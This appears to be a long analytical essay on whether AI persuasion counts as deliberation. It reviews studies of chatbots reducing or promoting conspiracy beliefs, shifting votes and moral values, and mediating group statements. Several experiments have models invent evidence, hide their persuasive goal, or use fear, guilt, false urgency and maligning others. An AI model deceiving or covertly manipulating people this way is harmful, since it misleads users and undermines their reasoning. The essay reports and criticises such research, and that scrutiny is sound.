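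When asked what had persuaded them, most people whose belief had fallen mentioned facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. They found that tailoring arguments to participants' values worked about as well as tailoring them to participants' information. The AI checked the fraud claims in both versions.

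The speaker's identity seems to matter less than the evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", though all were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, by about 5. Whether the chatbot was labeled an AI or an expert made no detectable difference to either result.

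Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent later described the speaker in terms that implied a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief fell by similar amounts whether they thought the speaker was a human or an AI, so the effect does not depend on people knowing that the speaker is a machine. No human wrote the messages, so the experiment does not show that a human expert would have done as well, and few people could produce so much relevant evidence on whatever theory a stranger named.

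Other work suggests that being perceived as a machine may even make a chatbot less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots reduce these beliefs "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that people also find a model less persuasive when they see it as politically biased.

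### The same method in reverse

All this suggests that people were weighing reasons. But evidence can also persuade people because it looks like evidence, and if that is what happened, a chatbot that invents facts should persuade them about as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them a model that argued for or against it. In three of the experiments, the models were allowed to make things up.

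| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models could raise belief about as easily as lower it, but very large changes were more common toward disbelief. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

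When participants had heard false claims, the researchers later told them that the model had misled them and used a second conversation to correct the claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 percent after a conversation in which GPT-4o made up evidence, then fell to 10 percent after the correction.

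The instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left the fall almost unchanged. The rise was smaller partly because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Even without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations in which it was meant to support it, and average belief fell by 14 points.

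### The Habermasian case

Strictly, a conversation about who planned an attack is deliberation only if it also leads people to reconsider a preference, a value or an interest, because a belief about who planned it is none of these. That is often likely, since someone who stops believing that an election was stolen has a reason to reconsider what she wants done about the result. In the 2024 experiments, people who had argued with the model became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory. Psychologists, including Costello and his co-authors, also use "deliberation" in a different sense, to mean a person's own careful thinking.

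With that qualification, both kinds of dialogue count as deliberation under the 2010 definition. Nobody threatened anyone, and both kinds apparently led people to reconsider what they thought and why. This result is uncomfortable because the invented evidence about aircraft qualifies just as an accurate explanation of vapour trails does.

Habermas's stricter account seems at first to do better. In the dialogues against conspiracy theories, the participant first explains her belief in her own words, and the model responds to the reasons she gives. She can dispute any of its claims and keep her opinion without penalty. The model has no rank or office that would give its words authority, and its effect on belief shrinks when the arguments are removed. This is close to what Habermas meant by the authority of the better argument.

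It also helps that the chatbot can persuade people who know its aim, unlike concealed strategic action, which depends on hiding its aim. In the original experiments, the researchers described the AI to participants as neutral. But *Just the Facts* found a large effect even among people who knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, so this concealment was unnecessary.

One objection is that the researchers fixed the model's conclusion before the conversations began. In 2024 they instructed it to "very effectively persuade" people out of whatever theory they named. About 1 percent named a true one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, and the model had the same instructions for them. Their belief did not fall, though there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

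A fixed conclusion does not by itself rule out deliberation. Witnesses and barristers have one too, and the Bloomfield jurors learned a good deal from a mayor who had campaigned against the road. The model told only to inform people did as well as the one told to persuade them. But unlike the people talking to a chatbot, the jurors also heard other witnesses who had an interest in pointing out what the mayor had left out.

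The model can also draw on far more information than the listener. In the original version of the dialogue, it made about 26 factual claims per conversation, more than anyone could check in eight minutes. People were probably not giving in to sheer volume, since the brief version, with half as many words, worked at least as well. People seek out this gap in knowledge when they consult experts, but it leaves the listener dependent on the speaker's honesty.

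The most serious objection is that the model was not open to persuasion. Habermas requires that the argument decide the matter, so each side must be open to losing. An excellent reply from a participant could change what the model wrote next, but not which side it was assigned to argue. Some models did abandon their assigned side in the later experiments, but apparently because of their training or an instruction to be accurate. There is no sign that participants persuaded them to do so.

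This objection defeats the claim that the dialogues meet Habermas's standard, and they fail the fuller reading of the mutual definition for the same reason. When the operator declares the aim, the exchange is open strategic action that happens to use good arguments. The success of the single message fits this description, since most of the effect required no reply from the listener. She may well have deliberated within herself, prompted by a well-aimed text, which is enough under the short definition.

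### Does truthfulness separate the two directions?

Honesty is a better requirement than truth for a definition of deliberation meant to include the accurate dialogues and exclude the others. An operator who gives a model permission to invent evidence does not meet it. Requiring that what the speaker says is true would be too strict. The environmental groups in Queensland were apparently wrong about the coral reefs, yet it would be odd to say that anyone who argued sincerely from that mistake was not deliberating.

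Still, the side a model argued did not fully determine whether its individual claims were honest. Costello and colleagues had another AI system check the models' claims. It rated as false 26.5 percent of the claims that GPT-4o without safeguards made for conspiracy theories and 11.8 percent of those made against them, so Dryzek's ban on lies would count against both.

Accurate claims can also mislead. Among the conversations in which standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about the same as the average. Researchers use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements. Suppose a chatbot tries to convince the shopkeeper that the council faked its pedestrian count. It could tell her that a developer met two councillors that spring, that the count took place on an unusually sunny day, and that the council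 has miscounted before. All of this might be true, but it would still mislead her, because the chatbot left out a second count, in November, that gave the same result.

The instruction to be accurate did reduce the effect, even when the model kept promoting the theory, perhaps partly by making the model more candid about context, though the experiments cannot isolate this. A truthfulness requirement that separated the two directions would therefore have to cover the whole impression a speaker gives. It is much harder to check whether an impression is fair than whether a sentence is true, and people who disagree about the subject will often disagree about what impression is fair.

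Christian Tarsney's test, which asks what people would endorse with more information and time, offers another way to distinguish arguing for a conspiracy theory from arguing against one. The corrections come close to applying this test. They reversed the increases in belief that the models had caused, whereas in the fourth experiment, the effect of arguing against a theory lasted even after any false claims the model had made were corrected. The comparison is not quite fair, because the correction was another conversation with an AI, and people may have trusted whichever one spoke last. The persistence of the 2024 results is more convincing, since those participants had two months to hear the other side. Nobody knows how long the induced beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers rightly corrected them.

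### What the listener could tell

Nothing in the participants' ratings suggests that they could reliably spot the misleading side. In the first experiment, they rated the model about equally unbiased whether it argued for or against the conspiracy theory. They also thought that the model promoting the theory had stronger arguments, gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking with it. However, a combined rating across all four experiments slightly favoured the models that argued against the theories.

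This may be partly because conversation is itself reassuring. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". People became more sceptical when they had tools outside the conversation for checking the chatbot's claims.

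People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, although private belief rose by about 20 points with three of the four models.

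Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that might be false, perhaps because it could damage their reputation. If so, the prospect of an audience led participants to do some of the checking that the conversation had not prompted. But the posts were only an exercise and no reader answered them, so the experiment cannot show whether participants would have kept their new beliefs after arguing with other people.

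## Chatbots instructed to shift votes and moral values

The chatbots that argued about conspiracy theories mostly disputed facts. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, chatbots argued about policies, candidates, and right and wrong, which are closer to the preferences and values in the definition of deliberation. The conversations were generally polite and nobody threatened the participants, but in some of them the researchers gave the chatbot a goal and told it not to reveal that goal. These experiments therefore test whether politeness and the absence of threats are enough for deliberation.

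### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The model argued for an assigned side on one of 707 issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for nine minutes on average.

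The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and that talking with it moved them about 3 points more. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

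The researchers also compared different versions of the chatbot to find out what made it more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently in the final stages | 3.5 |
| A second model chooses the reply it predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
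| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal information added little to persuasion, as in the Reddit experiment. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to use the sympathetic listening some human canvassers practise, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims a chatbot made, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points.

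Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of those claims, and it rated 81 percent as accurate. But the changes that made a chatbot more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

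The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Even so, listeners seem to have been poor at detecting the errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the study that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relation between how many of a speaker's claims were false and whether the listener thought the speaker had made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

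Listeners may also have had too little time to think. In that study, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. But the fast AI's effect did not fade sooner than the humans', as it should have if it had worked by preventing people from thinking. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect.

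### Candidates in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment, and another 500 discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

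In the United States, the chatbots raised the share of people who said they would vote for Kamala Harris by 3.1 points and for Donald Trump by 2.2, compared with people who had talked with the chatbot supporting the opponent. The effects were larger in Canada, at 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, at 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Americans probably moved less because most had already made up their minds about Trump. The American chatbots also mobilised people who already supported their assigned candidate. Trump's supporters, for example, rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot. This matters to a campaign, but it doesn't show that those supporters reconsidered anything.

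Facts mattered here too, though less consistently. When the model was told to avoid facts and evidence, Poilievre's gain in votes fell by about two-thirds, but the instruction made no clear difference for Carney or either Polish candidate.

In their reports on an early version of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the referees note that about a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month, and that the chatbot arguing for Trump made more false statements than the one arguing for Harris. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that such imbalances appeared even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. A model may have learned from better information about one side. A voter who assumes both chatbots are equally reliable will then be misled, although nobody intended it.

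One referee found the results mildly reassuring because the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate, unlike much of cable news and social media. The comparison is fair, but Argyle observes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, that the better argument can prevail only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Each participant in Lin and colleagues' study heard from an advocate for only one candidate.

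### Five minutes on a moral question

Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the chatbot's aim, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that concealed it. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral they found eight kinds of behaviour, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the behaviour again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change their rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, a control chatbot discussed a neutral subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

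| | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The prompts for both chatbots, printed in the appendix, contain an identical line asking for a respectful tone and instructing the chatbot to "avoid accusations, taking sides, and coercion". That line therefore cannot explain the difference between them. Only the persuading chatbot was instructed to push the rating in a particular direction without saying so, which conflicts with the instruction to avoid taking sides. It was also meant to raise its points through questions and comparisons, so a transcript could look much like a conversation with a chatbot forbidden to persuade.

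Teng and colleagues report that participants "remained unaware of the persuasive intent", but they did not ask participants whether they had noticed it. Their evidence is that people rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and people can like a chatbot while noticing that it is steering them. It is plausible that many participants didn't notice, but the study doesn't establish this.

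The claim that the changes lasted is also weaker than it looks. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them. To check for this, Teng and colleagues separated the control ratings that began above 5 from those that began below it. Neither set moved during the five minutes, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks, however, the control ratings that had begun above 5 fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign of lasting persuasion, but it could mean that the control ratings were catching up with the ones the chatbot had lowered. Comparing the whole change from the first rating to the last in the chatbot and control groups would test this, but Teng and colleagues compared the first rating with the second, and then the second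 with the third.

Another difficulty is that the control conversations, which were about cats, do not account for the effect of thinking about the case. Someone who spends five minutes considering the manager's motives may well reach a more moderate view without any persuasion, so some of what the study calls manipulation may have been ordinary reflection.

### Manipulative attempts and their effects

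In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measure attempts at manipulation separately from their effects, because a hidden aim can be wrong even when it changes nobody's mind. They distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which requires a transparent goal. They argue that manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's reasoning, but does "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the result is bad for that person. The EU's AI Act is narrower, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

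The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In one version, the researchers told the model not to deceive people or invent information, and in the other they told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and maligning other people. Afterwards, participants could back their view with a small part of their pay, for instance by giving it to a campaign group that they did not know was fictitious.

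A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight such techniques. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent from the other version. Both versions changed more opinions on policy than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but there was no detectable difference between the two versions on either measure.

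Results on the other subjects were less consistent. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing views on investments and at reversing their views on supplements. The version with only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening views on supplements. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model maligned others. These are only correlations, and the model may have resorted to fear with the people who were hardest to persuade.

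Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that an evaluation should report both attempts and effects. But their count of attempts overlooks the covert goal that both versions of the chatbot had. By their own definition, rational persuasion requires a transparent goal, so even the 91 percent of replies in which the judge found no manipulative technique fell short of rational persuasion. A search of the replies cannot detect this, because the goal appears in the instructions and not in any particular sentence of a reply.

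### What would have shown reflection

Revel and Pénigaud contrast the "instinctive" opinions that ordinary polls collect with the reflective ones people form by weighing competing considerations. A rating before a conversation and another after it amount to two ordinary polls, and extra thought may not show up in them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to get people to think a message through by making it interactive, and found it not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Each of the four main studies would have needed a further measure:

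- Hackenburg and colleagues had participants explain their opening view in their own words. Asking for an explanation again afterwards, along with the best objection to it, would have shown whether people's reasons had changed or only their ratings.
- Lin and colleagues could have used a version of the Deliberative Reason Index, with considerations about both candidates, before and after the conversation.
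- Teng and colleagues needed a chatbot that discussed the same behaviour without trying to change the rating. They could also have added new cases at the follow-up. Someone who has reconsidered a manager's favouritism should also judge a football coach's favouritism differently. The study offers one hint that people had not thought their new ratings through, because their views on how severely to punish the behaviour changed much less consistently.
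- Akbulut and colleagues explained the experiment to everyone at the end, with a video and a quiz. If they had then asked for people's opinions once more, they would have come close to applying Christian Tarsney's test of whether people endorse a change once they know more about how it came about.

### Whether a hidden aim matters

Several of these results support the view that people remain free to weigh what they hear. Participants could argue back, end the conversation or leave their rating unchanged. Facts and arguments produced most of the persuasion, while personal data and manipulative techniques added little. Lin and colleagues' participants changed their minds even though they knew what the chatbot was trying to do. The quality of an argument also doesn't depend on the motive of whoever offers it, so on this view a listener loses nothing by not knowing the motive.

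The shopkeeper loses a clue to what the speaker has left out. Suppose the council sets up a chatbot to answer questions about closing the shopping street, and secretly instructs it to win support. It gives her five true facts in favour of the closure. If she knew it was the council's advocate, she would ask what the other traders say, but if she believes it is a neutral adviser, she may take the five facts for a fair sample and stop looking. She can weigh each fact freely, but she is wrong about how complete the list is.

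Disclosure might have changed few ratings, as seems to have been the case in the conspiracy dialogues, but the definition of deliberation concerns the means of influence as well as its effect. The people in Hong Kong did not know that if they had rated the manager's favouritism a 4 instead of a 6, the same chatbot would have argued the opposite case. Most people would want to know that before giving its reasons any weight. A tutor may also argue against whatever a student says, but the student knows that it is an exercise.

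A conversation like this can still be deliberation under the literal 2010 wording if it led someone to reflect. But it fails Dryzek's stricter test and is a clear case of what Habermas called concealed strategic action. The instruction to be respectful does not change this, and it may make the concealment more effective, since people have little reason to be wary of a courteous questioner.

### One operator and many conversations

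One operator conducting thousands of conversations may be a problem even if each one leaves the listener free. For now, the direct effect on an election would probably be small. Suppose one voter in ten talks with a candidate's chatbot, it raises the candidate's support among them by 5 points, as Carney's did in Canada, and a third of the gain lasts until election day. The candidate's share of the vote would rise by about 0.17 points, which would matter only in a very close race. It may also be hard to get one voter in ten to discuss politics with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

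The more worrying effect is that people may have less to learn from one another. If everyone in a town has talked with the same chatbot, they have all heard the same selection of facts, and a public meeting may not bring out the facts it omitted. The Queensland jurors, by contrast, heard from rival witnesses. Newspaper owners have long had a similar power, but anyone can read a newspaper and a rival can answer it. Private conversations are harder to answer because outsiders cannot see them. An operator could even have the chatbot tell drivers that the street closure will be brief and cyclists that it will be permanent.

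Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues distinguish two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns might have better systems than poor ones. Or every campaign might use the same few systems, and the companies that supply them could then decide which positions a model will argue for. Giving all campaigns equal access would solve only the first problem. The researchers add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents, and that citizens might become better informed, depending on how accurate the chatbots are compared with the advocacy they replace.

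The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines "domination" as being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it. By this standard, people who get most of their political information from one company's chatbot are less free than they seem, even if the chatbot is fair today, because the company could change its instructions at any time without telling them. This idea of freedom goes beyond the short definition of deliberation, but it fits Hammond's view of deliberative democracy as a culture that resists domination. Rival chatbots would reduce the dependence only if people consulted more than one, and someone who has had a pleasant and apparently balanced conversation has little reason to try another chatbot.

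## The Habermas Machine as mediator

The people who talked with chatbots about candidates and moral values learned nothing about what other participants thought. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine also interacts with people one at a time, but it shows them statements of what their group has in common. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the system and its performance in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they gave it no side to argue for, so deception and pressure are smaller worries than in the earlier cases. It is less clear whether people who never address one another are deliberating.

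### From private opinions to a group statement

Participants worked in groups of about five and spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. The steps were:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, usually with reasons.
2. A language model turns the opinions into 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the 16, given what that person wrote.
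4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4, so that people have several statements to compare.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

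The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of critiques. Professional mediators call this kind of arrangement "caucus mediation", in which the mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The researchers trained the larger one, which writes the drafts, on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the smaller one, which predicts rankings, on those participants' rankings.

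### Choosing among three statements

Suppose the shopkeeper, the neighbour and the courier have written their opinions about closing the shopping street, and the first model has drafted three statements instead of sixteen:

- A: "The street should close to cars at ten, after the morning deliveries."
- B: "The street should stay open, with a lower speed limit."
- C: "We agree that children must be safe and that shops need deliveries. We disagree about whether that takes a closure."

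The second model gives each statement a score for how far each person is likely to agree with it. The researchers trained it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers a statement with score *x* to one with score *y* is 1/(1 + e^(*y* − *x*)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. The scores for the three statements might look like this, with each person's predicted ranking in brackets:

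| Statement | Shopkeeper | Neighbour | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (3rd) | 1.5 (1st) | −1.2 (3rd) |
| B | 0.4 (2nd) | −0.9 (3rd) | 1.1 (1st) |
| C | 1.4 (1st) | 0.5 (2nd) | 0.6 (2nd) |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The system instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. The shopkeeper and the courier rank C above A, and the shopkeeper and the neighbour rank C above B, so C wins both comparisons by two to one and is the overall winner.

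In larger groups, the comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose nine people prefer X to Y by 7 to 2, Y to Z by 6 to 3, and Z to X by 5 to 4. The Schulze method compares chains of wins, giving each chain the strength of its weakest win. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 6, while Z's direct win over X has a strength of 5, so X ranks above Z. X also ranks above Y, because its direct win has a strength of 7 and the chain from Y through Z to X has a strength of 5. X therefore wins overall. The method suits a system whose drafts may closely resemble one another, because near-copies of a statement do not split its vote.

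The system ignores the scores once it has converted them into rankings, so the neighbour's enthusiasm for A counts for no more than a mild preference. The rule picks a winner even if everyone dislikes every statement. A win is therefore not in itself evidence of agreement, so the researchers also had to ask people how strongly they endorsed the winning statement.

### The comparison with human mediators

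In 75 groups, the researchers randomly chose one of the six members to act as mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received some training and a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The other members compared the mediator's statement with the machine's and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time. This comparison did not include a round of critiques.

The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and longer statements got better ratings. But when the researchers controlled for length, they found that participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions or in whether they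 included the minority's view.

This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and a professional mediator might well have done better. Tessler and colleagues emphasize speed more, since the machine took seconds and people took several minutes.

The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To test whether this was only because they had put work into it, the researchers had another 50 groups compare revisions that used their critiques with revisions that ignored them. People gave higher rankings to the revisions that used their critiques, so what one participant wrote affected what the others later read.

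### Whether groups became less divided

The researchers measured "group agreement" by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. It rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such change in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

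In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues describe these people as having directly exchanged views, which somewhat overstates what they did, since they could not reply to anyone and wrote no critiques. The comparison shows that the machine's procedure brought people closer together than reading opinions did, but it doesn't show that the procedure works better than a conversation.

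The procedure may also matter more than the machine. When a group preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, its members converged to a similar degree. This finding was exploratory, but it suggests that a person who collected opinions privately and drafted a good statement could have a similar effect.

### Minority views

About 77 percent of the discussions began with some disagreement. To find out how much weight the statements gave each side, the researchers used a program to convert each text into a list of 768 numbers, then located it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and the first statements gave its opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

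This is good evidence that the machine did not simply side with the majority. But a statement's position on a line between yes and no doesn't show whether it included the minority's reasons. People also still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent, depending on the set of groups.

Some of this movement could be conformity, though two results count against it. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority, and the people who read one another's opinions did not converge, even though they could see which side was larger. A subtler pressure is still possible, since a dissenter may find a statement that begins "We believe" harder to resist than four separate opinions.

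### A citizens' assembly without witnesses

The researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which runs citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people representative of the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again, and on five of the questions, opinion also moved in a consistent direction across the groups.

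| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the other three. Opinion on Brexit did not shift. The researchers also checked whether the machine had caused the shifts by favouring one side. Groups whose statements leaned more towards a position did not clearly move further towards it. But this check only compares groups, so it would miss a slant that all the groups' statements shared.

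The assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony of an ordinary citizens' assembly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which includes a sample description of the system, notes that the system does not inform participants and is meant for people who are already informed. If several Bloomfield jurors had given the Habermas Machine their mistaken belief about the reefs, with no witnesses to correct them, the group statement might well have repeated the mistake. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, and recommend using the system only as part of a larger process.

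### Later work

These 2024 results come from experiments run in 2023. Chinchilla did better at the task than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had not been specially trained for it. Current models are much stronger, so a new version would probably write better statements, but participants would be just as isolated from one another. Nicolás Palomo Hernández observes in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that DeepMind had not released the system to the public and that only its designers had tested it.

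In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider how to scale up the Habermas Machine. They warn that trying to please a thousand people at once could produce bland statements, and that nobody could easily check such a statement against a thousand opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everyone. People could inspect the statements at every level.

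This would make the process easier to check, but it could leave out the views of small minorities. If one resident in ten holds an objection and these people are spread evenly, each table has one of them. All 100 tables could leave the objection out of their statements, and it would never reach the second stage. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) supports this concern, citing research showing that language models' summaries systematically under-represent minority perspectives.

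People still have to read, write and return to the deliberation, however fast the machine is. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf.

### Do people have to address one another?

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra compares the system's users to people in isolated pods, and argues that finding consensus without human interaction "cannot reasonably be called deliberation". Palomo Hernández similarly objects that participants write twice and evaluate statements twice, but never defend an opinion to someone who disagrees. He accepts that the machine might encourage individual reflection, but not that this is a public exchange of reasons.

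Under the short definition, the Habermas Machine's process counts as deliberation whenever a statement leads someone to reconsider. The mutual definition is harder to satisfy, but a minimal reading of it lets participants communicate through a draft. Suppose the courier writes in his critique that parcels arrive all afternoon, the revised statement mentions afternoon deliveries, and the shopkeeper then reconsiders ten o'clock. His point has reached her through the draft, as her critique can reach him.

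But the shopkeeper can't ask the courier how many parcels he means, and he will never find out whether she took his point seriously. Habermas's rules allow everyone to question any assertion, but here people can question only the group statement, which no person has to defend. So even if everyone reflects, the system doesn't meet Gutmann and Thompson's requirement that citizens give one another reasons.

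This also makes it harder to detect insincerity. Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that the system assumes people report their views honestly. The courier could write that any closure would put him out of work, hoping to pull the statement his way. At a meeting, somebody could ask him whether that was true. Because the system converts scores into rankings, he gains less by exaggerating how strongly he feels, but he can still gain by misreporting what he wants.

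The defenders argue that keeping participants apart may help them write more frankly, because they don't have to worry about what the others will think of them. This is a good argument, especially for people who would say nothing at a public meeting. Tessler, Evans and colleagues agree that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely missing, but consider it an open question whether a group needs them to write a good proposal or carry it out. They add that decisions affect many people who are not in the room, and that a digital process could include more of them. Including more people may justify using the system, but it does not make the process more deliberative.

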